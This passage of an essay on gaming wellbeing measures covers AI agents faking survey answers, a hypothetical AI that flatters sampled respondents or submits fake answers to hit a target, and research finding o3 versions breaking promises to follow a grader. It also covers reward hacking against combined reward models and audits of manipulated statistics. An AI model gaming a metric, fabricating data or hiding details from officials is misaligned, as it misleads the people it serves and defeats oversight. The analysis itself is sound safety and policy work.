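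Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys, using five tests that people rarely fail and AI agents often do. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the figure ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed online may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. On Mechanical Turk, there were enough suspected AI answers to shift the average on one of the survey's questions.

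The researchers also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could evade them. The final version was never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 participants earned. That would deter someone who was after the payment, but not a local government with millions in funding at stake.

Most official wellbeing surveys are much safer, because statisticians choose the addresses or telephone numbers. Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune. The risk is greater if a local authority measures its own progress with a cheap online panel.

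### A region that wants 7.1

Suppose a region has a million adults with an average life satisfaction of 7.0, and its government surveys 2,000 of them each year. The government tells an AI system to raise the average to 7.1. The system would have to add 100,000 points of life satisfaction across the population, an average of 0.1 per adult, to do this honestly, but only 200 points to the respondents' answers to change just the published figure.

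The table lists some of its options, from cheapest to most expensive. The costs and effects are invented, except for the $6.23 cost of each fake answer, which comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and the 0.46-point gain from each new job, which comes from the British estimates.

| Option | What it takes | Cost | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put cheerful questions first | Control of the questionnaire | Almost nothing | No |
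| Flatter the respondents just before their interviews | 2,000 chats at 10 cents each | $200 | No |
| Submit fake answers of 10 | 69 answers | $430 | No |
| Flatter every adult before the survey | A million chats at 10 cents each | $100,000 | No |
| Help every adult to find care, benefits and company | An AI assistant at $20 a person | $20 million | Yes |
| Treat depression | 100,000 patients at $1,000 each, gaining a point each | $100 million | Yes |
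| Create jobs | 217,000 jobs at $10,000 each | $2.2 billion | Yes |

The honest options are good value. The assistant costs $200 for each point of life satisfaction, and all the benefit goes to residents. But a system that minimises the cost of reaching 7.1 would choose one of the first four options, which do residents no lasting good.

Several conditions would favour the dishonest options. If the system can find out who is in the sample, flattery costs $200 instead of $100,000. If the survey moves from interviews to an open online panel, fake answers become possible, and a smaller sample requires fewer of them. An early deadline also matters, because therapy and job creation take time while a chat can affect an answer the same day.

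The risk of punishment makes them more expensive:

full cost = direct cost + chance of detection × penalty

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the penalty for fake answers has to be about $200 million before the assistant becomes the cheaper choice. A much smaller penalty would deter most officials, since they could lose their careers or go to prison. An AI system has no career to lose, so a penalty affects its choice only if its objective includes that penalty.

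Some options are harder to classify. For example, the system could persuade residents, over months of conversation, to expect less from life, so that they sincerely report an 8.

The instruction also matters, because a system told to reach an average of 7.1 can stop there, while one told to raise the average as far as possible would keep going. Honest ways to raise the average become harder to find once everyone with depression has had treatment, but fake answers remain just as easy to add. Even if the survey were secure, the system could take resources from anything the score leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

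### Whether the system would follow the intent

Current AI models can infer what people mean by an instruction. A government that asked one to raise life satisfaction would not have to explain that it did not want fake survey answers. This is an advantage over older systems such as Facebook's ranking formula, which had no representation of what its designers wanted beyond the points it counted.

However, a model can represent its developers' wishes and still act on something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded the model for finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.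 Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. In both cases it followed the grader's preference over the leadership's. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, which suggests that the tendency grew during training. The researchers also tested an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b. After training that taught it to cheat on tests, the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

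The o3 versions had no safety training, so these rates do not apply to the models that people use. But they do show that understanding the intent is not enough. The results also suggest that giving a model a target differs from training it on one. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment behaved well until they trained it on users' ratings. A region that asks an existing model for policy ideas probably runs a fairly small risk of this kind. The risk is larger if the region repeatedly retrains the model on the ideas that raised the score.

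A second objection is that officials control most of the actions available to the system. It cannot rewrite the questionnaire, spend $20 million or obtain the list of respondents without permission. In the invented region, an honest official who could reject any plan would block the first four options in the table.

This protection depends on the official. Someone whose promotion depends on reaching 7.1 may welcome an easy way to do it, and can blame the system if auditors find out. An honest official can reject only what they recognise as dishonest. The system might propose a housing policy that works mainly by moving unhappy tenants out of the sampling frame, and the proposal could contain no false statements. If its developers also trained it on which proposals officials accept, approval would become another target, and the system could learn to leave out the details that make officials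 hesitate.

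## Using several measures and limiting the pressure on each

The invented region judged its AI system by one number from one survey, so the system had only one thing to distort. A government could add other measures or reward gains on each measure less strongly. Both can reduce Goodhart effects, but additional measures help much less if they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### How much several measures help

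When a ministry picks policies by a single measure, and the goal and the error each have a variance of 1, half of the apparent gain is real. Suppose the ministry instead averages J measures with equally large errors, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the error that remains:

error variance of the average = 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J

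share of the apparent gain that is real = 1 ÷ (1 + error variance of the average)

| Measures averaged | Correlation between errors | Share of apparent gain that is real | True value of the best of 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.97 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.05 |

With a correlation of 0.5, four measures are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never make them equivalent to more than two. This matters more when a ministry compares more policies, because Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the overstatement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. It rises by 41 per cent between 100 and 10,000 policies. The ministry could offset that increase by doubling the number of independent measures, but not by adding measures that share the same error.

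Shared errors also can't be detected from the scores. If four surveys all show a town improving by 0.3 points, either life there got better or every survey is 0.3 points too high, and the scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds generally. Disagreement between measures reveals only the errors that averaging would reduce anyway, so agreement is reassuring only if there is outside reason to think the errors are independent.

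Setting a target can make errors in different measures more correlated. Errors in answers about income and happiness normally have different causes, but the booklet in Jiangsu gave villagers answers to 16 questions at once. An estimate of the correlation between errors from surveys conducted before the target was set may therefore be too low.

### Whether many indicators are harder to manipulate

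Frey and Gallus recommend many indicators instead of one national happiness index. They argue that politicians find it hard to manipulate many figures at once, and that observers can detect distortions more easily with more figures to compare. They offer no data for either claim, but the Chinese and English cases provide some.

The claim that using several measures reduces gaming has little support. Chinese officials were evaluated on both growth and revenue, and they inflated both. English hospitals had about 50 targets and indicators but still gamed the few that managers' jobs depended on. Manheim points out that more measures do not help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop cheating, and it takes up more teaching time.

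Using several measures makes manipulation more likely to be detected if each measure has to be falsified separately. If each false figure has an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, an official who falsifies four has a 34 per cent chance of being caught. If all four figures come from the same answer sheet, the official can falsify them together, and the chance of being caught may still be only 10 per cent.

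A second measure can help reveal that the first has been manipulated. Economists found exaggerated industrial output figures by comparing them with tax receipts, and patients' own reports cast doubt on hospitals' records of emergency waits. In both cases, the second measure came from people who had no reason to inflate it. Another indicator from the same office as the first would have been much less useful.

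### A composite index or a dashboard

A composite index lets a government offset losses in one component with gains in another. Suppose a town scores 60 out of 100 for both health and roads. Each £1 million the council moves from health to roads raises the roads score by one point and lowers the health score by half a point. The split that gives the council the highest index score depends on how the index combines the two.

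| Index | Health | Roads | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (square root of health × roads) | 45 | 90 | 63.6 |
| Average, but health must stay at 55 or more | 55 | 70 | 62.5 |
| The lower of the two | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If residents value a point for roads and a point for health equally, the council is right to move the money, and the simple average leads to the best result. But the weights may be wrong, or one score may be cheaper to raise because the council can falsify it. Under the simple average, a false 20-point gain for roads would cancel out a real 20-point fall in health, but it could not hide the fall if the index were the lower of the two scores. However, an index built that way depends entirely on one score, so an error in that score can misdirect the whole budget. Bhutan's index gives no credit for exceeding a cutoff,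 which limits, without preventing, the use of gains in one component to offset falls in another.

An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose healthy adults average 7.6 in one town and 7.4 in another, while chronically ill adults average 6.1 and 5.9. The first town has the higher average for both groups. But if 30 per cent of its adults are ill, compared with 10 per cent in the second, its overall average is lower, at 7.15 against 7.25. Manheim gives a similar example from American education and recommends comparing the groups directly.

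A dashboard keeps such differences visible and leaves the trade-offs to politicians and voters. It also lets ministers and their opponents each describe the country accurately while citing only the figures that suit them. The ONS publishes seven headline measures of national wellbeing every quarter and 59 measures every year. In September 2026 it reported that GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had risen, but that self-reported health and the share of young people outside work and education were worse than five years earlier.

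The more measures there are, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to improve by chance. Suppose nothing has changed, and each measure independently has a 1 in 40 chance of showing a significant improvement. The chance that at least one will do so is 78 per cent with 59 measures and 16 per cent with seven. A short list that the statistics office fixes in advance therefore makes it harder to pick out a chance improvement, although it leaves out more aspects of wellbeing.

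The same choice has divided opinion internationally. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend a "limited set" of indicators to complement GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes 31. According to a United Nations summary of discussions (2026), some people want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single composite index. The summary also mentions that the measures could eventually inform decisions about development finance. Countries would then have a financial interest in particular figures, and a dashboard would not protect those figures from manipulation.

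### Floors and paired measures

A floor limits how far one outcome can fall in exchange for gains in another, as with the health score above. People need to agree only on what is unacceptable, not on exact weights. But they may treat the limit as the new standard. In Manheim's example, regulators capped airline crews' working hours for safety. Airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, so some crews may have ended up more tired than before.

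Paired measures work by rewarding two things that compete. If the English eye department's target had counted follow-up appointments as well as new ones, the department would have gained nothing by delaying follow-ups. A government could pair mean life satisfaction with the number of people outside the survey's sampling frame, so that moving unhappy residents into institutions would improve the first figure and worsen the second.

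Manheim argues that even a rudimentary or biased second measure can help if it covers a neglected outcome, because that outcome otherwise has a weight of zero. In the example of the town official, a bonus of 0.5 for services alone left welfare at its original level of 0.67. Adding a bonus of 0.25 for flood defences would raise welfare to 0.88, assuming the official responds with real work. If the official can easily fake the flood figures, the town may get false reports instead of better defences.

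### Secret, random and retrospective measures

Manheim also considers ways to stop people from knowing exactly what to game. The most familiar is secrecy. For example, pupils know the subject of an exam but not the questions, so they have to study the whole subject. Secrecy works only if people understand the goal, and it becomes less effective as they work out the measure from past rewards. It can also create an opportunity for corruption, because those who know the secret can sell it or use it themselves.

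Publishing the questionnaire makes it harder for a national government to change the survey in its own favour, but it also shows local officials which questions to coach people on. A statistical office could publish a large pool of questions, draw some at random just before the interviews and announce afterwards which it had used. However, the life satisfaction question has to stay the same so that results can be compared across years, so this would protect only the other questions.

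Randomizing the weights of public measures makes the reward for gaming any one of them less certain. If different towns get different weights at random, researchers can also compare how officials respond. However, two mayors with identical results may receive different rewards, and officials may put in less effort if they think the outcome is random.

A government could instead choose the measures after seeing the results, and ignore any that someone has obviously manipulated. This gives officials a reason not to game a measure, since the government might then discard it. But whoever chooses the measures can also use that power to reward friends or justify a decision already taken. Manheim suggests having an uninvolved third party choose, with power only to drop or reweight items on a list fixed beforehand. Even then, officials would have to wait longer to learn how well they were doing.

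Another option is to use human judgement, such as having programmers rate one another's work instead of counting their lines of code. Colleagues can spot sloppy work that would score well on a line count, but people can flatter their assessors, and rivals for the same bonus may mark each other down.

### When uncertain rewards work

In 1830, Jeremy Bentham proposed using uncertainty to spread effort in civil service exams, and Bevan and Hood later called for more randomness in assessing English hospitals. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this approach should succeed. In their model, an employer wants an official to balance two tasks, but only the official knows which is easier.

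If the employer announces a bonus for each task, the official concentrates on whichever pays better for the effort. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such published contracts, with pay rising in proportion to results, can get both kinds of official to work on both tasks. The employer can instead toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns the larger bonus. An official who dislikes risk will then do some of each as insurance.

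Suppose the harder task takes 25 per cent more effort per unit, and the official's risk aversion is 4, a value from the researchers' examples. With a published bonus of 0.5 on each task, the official produces 0.50 units of the easier task and none of the harder one. If a coin toss instead decides which task earns a bonus of 1, the official produces 0.23 units of the easier task and 0.17 of the harder one. The work is far more balanced, but there is less of it, and the employer must pay the official more to accept the risk.

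Ederer and colleagues show that uncertainty is worth this cost only if the official has private knowledge about the tasks, is sufficiently risk-averse, and does work in which balance between tasks matters enough. If any of these conditions fails, some published contract does better. Uncertain rewards are most attractive when the official only slightly prefers one task, or when the errors in the two measures are small or highly correlated. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging the measures, but they also reduce what the employer loses by rewarding only one.

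These results are theoretical, and they depend on people being averse to risk. An AI system that maximises its expected score has no such aversion. It would treat the coin toss as equivalent to a certain bonus of half the size on each task, and do only the easier one. Random weights could still protect a survey from such a system if they removed the expected gain from gaming.

### Aiming for less than the maximum

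Another approach is to keep the measure but put less pressure on it. Manheim recommends rewarding people for reaching a good standard instead of for the highest possible score, so that those who have reached it have no reason to keep gaming the measure. People may still cheat to reach the standard, or ease off once they have passed it. Some schemes for trading emission credits failed partly because their targets were too easy, and participants who met them had no reason to do more.

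How selective a ministry should be when choosing towns to copy depends on how likely large errors are. Suppose it chooses from the earlier league table of 10,000 towns, where a new questionnaire inflated 50 of the results. The top 50 towns have an average true gain of about zero, while the top 500 average about 0.13 points. Without the questionnaire error, the top 50 would have averaged 0.20 points and the top 500 about 0.15. Copying the top 500 instead of the top 50 therefore gives up a quarter of the benefit if the data are sound, but keeps most of it if some results are inflated.

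AI developers often limit optimization by penalizing a model for moving too far from an earlier version. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that they do this because neither the earlier model nor the reward is perfect. A related method penalizes a model more where its estimated reward is less trustworthy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward has to be reliable wherever optimization will search, not just on existing data.

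A government could do the same with new policies. Let d be the distance from present policy, and suppose the gain estimated from the survey is 2d while the true gain is 2d − d². Without a penalty, the government would go as far as it could and eventually do harm. If it subtracts c × d² from the estimate, it will choose d = 1/c.

| Penalty (c) | Distance chosen (d) | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
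| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

In this example, doubling the ideal penalty loses a quarter of the possible benefit, while halving it loses all the benefit. A larger penalty is less attractive where present policy is terrible, because it discourages changing that policy. The government must also choose the right measure of distance from present policy. Flattering 2,000 survey respondents for $200 would barely alter the region's budget, so a penalty on changes in spending would not prevent it.

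### Combined reward models in AI training

AI researchers have tested several of these ideas on reward models, which score answers during training by predicting how people would rate them. Combining several reward models resembles averaging several wellbeing indicators, except that researchers can use problems with known answers to check whether higher scores mean better answers.

Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, then used five AI judges to pick the best answer to each. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.5 per cent for the best single judge's choice, a difference that could be due to chance. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the judges usually missed a correct answer when there was one. The five together chose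 correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single judge and overstated the quality of their choice by less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including giving each answer its lowest score from any judge, did not clearly work better than the plain average. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, close to the result in the example with a correlation of 0.5.

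*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models have no systematic bias, combining more of them brings the trained model closer to the best achievable result. The gap shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Combining reward models that share the same flaws does not eliminate the problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises a comparison in which reward models that differed only in their final layer gave less protection than ones with adjustments throughout. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Afrin and Shihab, found more benefit when the models already differed before the final stage of training. The equivalent for a wellbeing survey would be to use separate organisations with their own samples and interview methods, rather than to add questions to the same interview.

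Training a model against the combined score is a harder test than choosing among finished answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model earned a reward according to how strongly four models, including itself, endorsed its answers to maths problems. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the combined reward kept rising. Stopping early would have kept the improvement, but the researchers could see when accuracy began to fall only because they had the correct answers.

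## Auditing the numbers and separating measurement from reward

An audit checks a figure against evidence that the people under pressure do not control. It can catch a false record, such as the ambulance times that staff in Wiltshire altered, but not a true record of the wrong thing. The English eye department that delayed follow-up appointments recorded its waits for new patients accurately, so an auditor checking those records would have found nothing wrong while patients lost their sight.

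### Air-quality readings in Chinese cities

Between 2006 and 2010, air quality made up 20 points of a Chinese city's 100-point environmental grade. The score depended on the number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was below 100. A city scored zero if 30 per cent of days qualified and the full 20 points if 85 per cent did, with each extra day in between worth about a tenth of a point. Cities reported their own readings, and slightly lowering a reading just above the cut-off was enough to gain a day.

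*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. In about half of them, the distribution of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) readings had a sudden break at the cut-off for a "blue-sky day". Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide readings had no such break, but these pollutants rarely prevented a city from recording a blue-sky day. Suspicious readings were more likely on clear days with little wind, when pollution would build up but residents would be less likely to doubt a good result.

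The test is meant to detect false readings rather than real cuts in pollution. A city that closes factories for a day may get more readings below the cut-off, but it cannot control pollution precisely enough to create a sudden break there. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because it depends on assumptions like this one. The test would not detect a city that understated every reading by the same proportion.

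*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) could also detect that kind of under-reporting. It studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities as China automated its network, mostly in 2012 and 2013. Before automation, local environmental bureaus submitted unvalidated readings, so they could leave out hours with high pollution or enter a lower number. The new system sent readings to the central government in real time, but the PM10 measuring equipment stayed the same.

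After automation, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the post-automation average, and it stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had probably not changed. Of the 74 cities with separate estimates, 33 had significantly under-reported their pollution. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the false readings had left people less protected, although the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time.

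Automation protects a reading only after the monitor has taken it. Caixin Global (2017) reports that five environmental officials in Xi'an were arrested for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. A separately run monitor can help expose such tampering. The US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings in 2008, and Greenstone and colleagues credit them with raising public doubts about the official figures. According to *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021), Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found significant differences between local and American readings in all five cities they studied.

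### Cleaner air on monitored days

Accurate monitors can still mislead if people know when they will be running. Many American sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare those days with the rest. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished after a period of clean air. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and it disappeared at other sites after their monitors were shut down.

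Local governments may have helped to coordinate these reductions. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings do some good by asking people to pollute less, but residents need them just as much on the five unmonitored days.

If ground-level pollution follows the satellite measure, a 7 per cent gap makes the recorded average about 6 per cent too low. A county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms would record 14.6 and meet the limit of 15 that applied at the time, and an auditor who checked every entry would find no error.

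Monitoring every day would solve this problem, but it costs about twice as much per site. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution was about 9 per cent higher on days when certain sites with a one-day-in-three schedule were offline, and about 4 per cent higher when certain daily sites were offline. The inspectors did not accuse any particular site of misconduct. A wildfire, for example, could both pollute the air and interrupt a monitor, but local agencies could also switch monitors off when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test for this possibility in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. The inspectors recommended restricting access to the schedule and regularly comparing monitor readings with other pollution data, and the EPA agreed to both.

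A wellbeing survey with a known date has the same weakness, since a mayor can time tax rebates or a festival to cheer people up the week of the survey. Spreading interviews over the whole year makes such timing much less worthwhile.

### When funding follows reported numbers

Household surveys can reveal exaggeration in the records of schools and clinics. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared the two kinds of data across African countries. Several governments had replaced primary school fees with a grant to schools for each pupil, which gave schools a reason to report more pupils. According to the Center for Global Development's summary of the research, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, official enrolment exceeded survey estimates by 2.4 percentage points before the change, and the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

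*Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Center for Global Development, 2014) reports that official records in Tanzania suggested nearly every child was in primary school, while surveys found that one in six children aged 7 to 13 was not enrolled. Part of such a gap may arise without deliberate misreporting, because registers can include children who rarely attend. Abolishing fees might increase the number of such children, since parents could then register them for free.

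Vaccination figures had a similar problem. In 2000 GAVI, an international vaccine fund, began to pay poor countries $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. A study summarised by the University of Washington found that 16 of 51 countries reported more than twice the actual increase in vaccinated children. Sandefur and Glassman later estimated that the payments led to a 5 per cent overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries. Over-reporting grew for the rewarded vaccine but not for the measles vaccine, which makes a general decline in record-keeping a less likely explanation.

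Other evidence suggests that the payments were not the main reason for inaccurate records. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* used 71 national surveys and found that official records overstated coverage of DTP3 and four other vaccines by similar amounts, whether or not a country was eligible for GAVI funding. Because it compared levels, it does not rule out that overstatement increased after the payments began. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* finds that governments' estimates became increasingly optimistic up to 2017, for reasons its researchers could not establish.

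A funder could pay according to an independent survey instead of a government's own records. This removes most of the reward for falsifying records, but it makes payments less predictable. With 1,000 children in each survey and coverage of about 80 per cent, the estimated change has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A country that improved by 3 points could easily show no statistically significant change. To limit this problem, funders would need larger surveys or weaker rewards.

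### Who controls the statisticians

An independent survey is only as trustworthy as the body that runs it. In 2010, only 12 of the African Union's 54 member countries had an autonomous statistics office, and in the rest the office came under a ministry. The Center for Global Development recommends giving these offices more independence from ministries and more reliable funding, because an office that has to ask for money every year is easy to pressure.

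Argentina's official inflation figure lost credibility after the government replaced staff responsible for the price index at the statistics office in 2007. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation of about 20 per cent a year between 2007 and 2011, when the official rate was about 8 per cent. The government manipulated the figures until 2015. *Citizens Are Not Fooled by Fake Statistics*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes research by Cavallo and two colleagues which found that Argentines recognised that the official figures were false. False life satisfaction figures would be harder to detect, because shoppers know what they pay for food but nobody can judge from daily life whether a country's average life satisfaction is 7.0 or 7.3.

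An international organisation may not be independent either. The World Bank did not report to governments in the way a national statistics office does, but it needed money from the governments it ranked in its *Doing Business* report. The report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments competed to rise in the ranking. The Bank ended the report in September 2021, after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found improper changes to several countries' data. Staff had raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition while the Bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. The investigators said the Bank's leadership had pressured staff. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied wrongdoing.

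In the United States, the law that created the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives its commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed". On 1 August 2025, the bureau reported weak job growth and reduced its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Hours later, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) notes that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication.

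McEntarfer's dismissal does not seem to have corrupted the figures. Mutikani (2026) reports that there has been no evidence of manipulation. Trump withdrew the nomination of E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, after some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist from within the bureau. Hours before the vote, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

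By one estimate, however, more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau has also collected fewer consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Heckman (2026), in *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*, reports that Bobby Scott, a senior House Democrat, called for a hearing on staff losses across the statistical agencies. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, the economist Heidi Shierholz said that whistleblowers would expose direct interference, but that lost trust and resources might do more damage in the long run.

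*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public trust in the bureau's figures is worth about $25 for every dollar of its budget. The estimate is based on the rise in economic policy uncertainty after the dismissal. It is very rough, partly because the new tariffs Trump had announced the evening before could also have increased uncertainty.

Publicity may have protected the jobs figures. At least 86 news outlets covered McEntarfer's dismissal within four days. The American Statistical Association found only 11 articles, along with public radio coverage, about the removal of the head of education statistics in February 2025, and about eight articles about the director of justice statistics, who lost the post in 2005 after refusing to alter a summary of a survey on traffic stops. Financial markets do not depend on life satisfaction figures, so the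 dismissal of the head of a wellbeing survey would probably get as little attention.

### Unpredictable checks

Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in the English target regime. The government had little reason to look for false waiting times because it also wanted the figures to improve. Soviet supervisors had a similar conflict of interest, and some encouraged the factories they oversaw to game their targets. Bevan and Hood want a specialised body to audit performance data, like the "Office of Performance Data" that Robert Behn had proposed.

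They would also make targets and checks less predictable. The government would publish its procedures in advance but withhold the details until managers could no longer exploit them. They compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are without knowing which are switched on or what speed triggers them. A government that can audit only ten of 100 towns could announce that it will draw ten at random. Keeping the list secret would give every official a 10 per cent chance of an audit, whereas publishing it beforehand would let officials in the other 90 towns falsify their scores safely. With a secret draw, the penalty would still have to be more than ten times the bonus to make cheating unprofitable.

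Auditors can't rely on statistical warning signs alone, because people who know the test can avoid triggering it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Researchers later calculated that a method of monitoring death rates would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold, he would have kept the number of deaths below it, while the monitoring put innocent doctors under suspicion.

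They therefore recommend random visits as well. Inspectors can see things that even accurate records don't show, such as ambulances queueing outside a hospital, and can hear from staff. Research on American and Australian nursing homes found that inspectors got a useful tip from an employee on almost every visit. But visits are expensive, and the cost of random monitoring is one reason the EPA chose a fixed schedule.

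China has adopted a version of these checks for its 2026 agricultural census. According to Digital Watch's *New China rules broaden 2026 agricultural census and tighten data controls*, the rules add spot checks after the count, remote sensing and heavier penalties for falsification.

### Auditing answers that have no true value

Someone who rates their wellbeing 8 in March and 6 in May may have lied, changed their mind or had a bad spring, so an auditor has to look for signs of interference across many answers. A national office can prevent some tampering by employing the interviewers itself and having their devices send answers directly to its own computers, so that no local clerk can change a 2 to a 5. Coaching would still work, much as stuffing yarn into air monitors did in Xi'an, because the system would transmit whatever respondents had learned to say.

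A second organisation could repeat the survey, unannounced, with its own sample. If the standard deviation of answers is 2 points and each survey reaches 1,000 people, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.09. The comparison would almost certainly reveal coaching that added half a point to the official result but not to the repeat. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a tenth of a point would require about 6,300 people in each survey, which is unrealistic for most towns. The larger weakness is that residents may give the coached answer both times. The second survey could ask about life satisfaction among questions on other subjects, so that residents don't recognise it, but officials would eventually learn about that too.

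Auditors could also call back some of the original respondents to confirm that the interviews took place, which would catch interviewers who make up answers. Michael Robbins and Noble Kuriakose concluded that about one in five international surveys contains fabricated data, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2016). They looked for respondents with nearly identical answers, but researchers at the Pew Research Center objected that honest respondents can also produce such matches. A callback is more direct evidence, but it cannot show whether a real respondent answered honestly.

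Auditors might detect social pressure by comparing survey modes, such as telephone interviews and private online forms. People often give higher answers to an interviewer, so auditors should look for a change in the usual gap. If telephone answers rise from 7.4 to 7.8 after a town gets a target, while private answers rise only from 7.2 to 7.3, the gap has grown by 0.3 points. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The office would have to assign people to each mode at random, because people who choose different modes may differ in other ways. This method would miss a campaign that persuaded people to give higher answers everywhere, and frightened residents may not believe that an online form is private.

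Behavioural and health data are harder to distort by coaching than survey answers, but they are only loosely related to life satisfaction. If an index of separations, sick leave and hospital admissions had a correlation of 0.5 with towns' true average satisfaction, knowing the index would narrow the range of plausible averages by only 13 per cent. The relationship can also change for good reasons. For example, more people may receive antidepressants because a town has improved its mental health care. These data are best used to choose which towns to investigate. If a mismatch between these data and the survey results brought automatic penalties, officials would have a reason to manipulate the health records as well.

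Whistleblowers can reveal coaching even when the answers look normal, as villagers in Jiangsu did when they talked to journalists. In England, nine NHS trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, and five of the cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. A wellbeing survey could give residents and interviewers a confidential way to contact a body outside the government being judged, with legal protection for their jobs. But governments can remove such protection. The Trump administration is removing job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, and Erica Groshen, a former head of the labour statistics bureau, told Mutikani of fears that this will include statisticians.

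A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a survey is honest, because people may be afraid to complain or may not know that anything is wrong. For example, if an AI system had flattered respondents individually before their interviews, they would have little to report. Auditors would need access to the system's conversation logs and the list of people in the sample to detect this.
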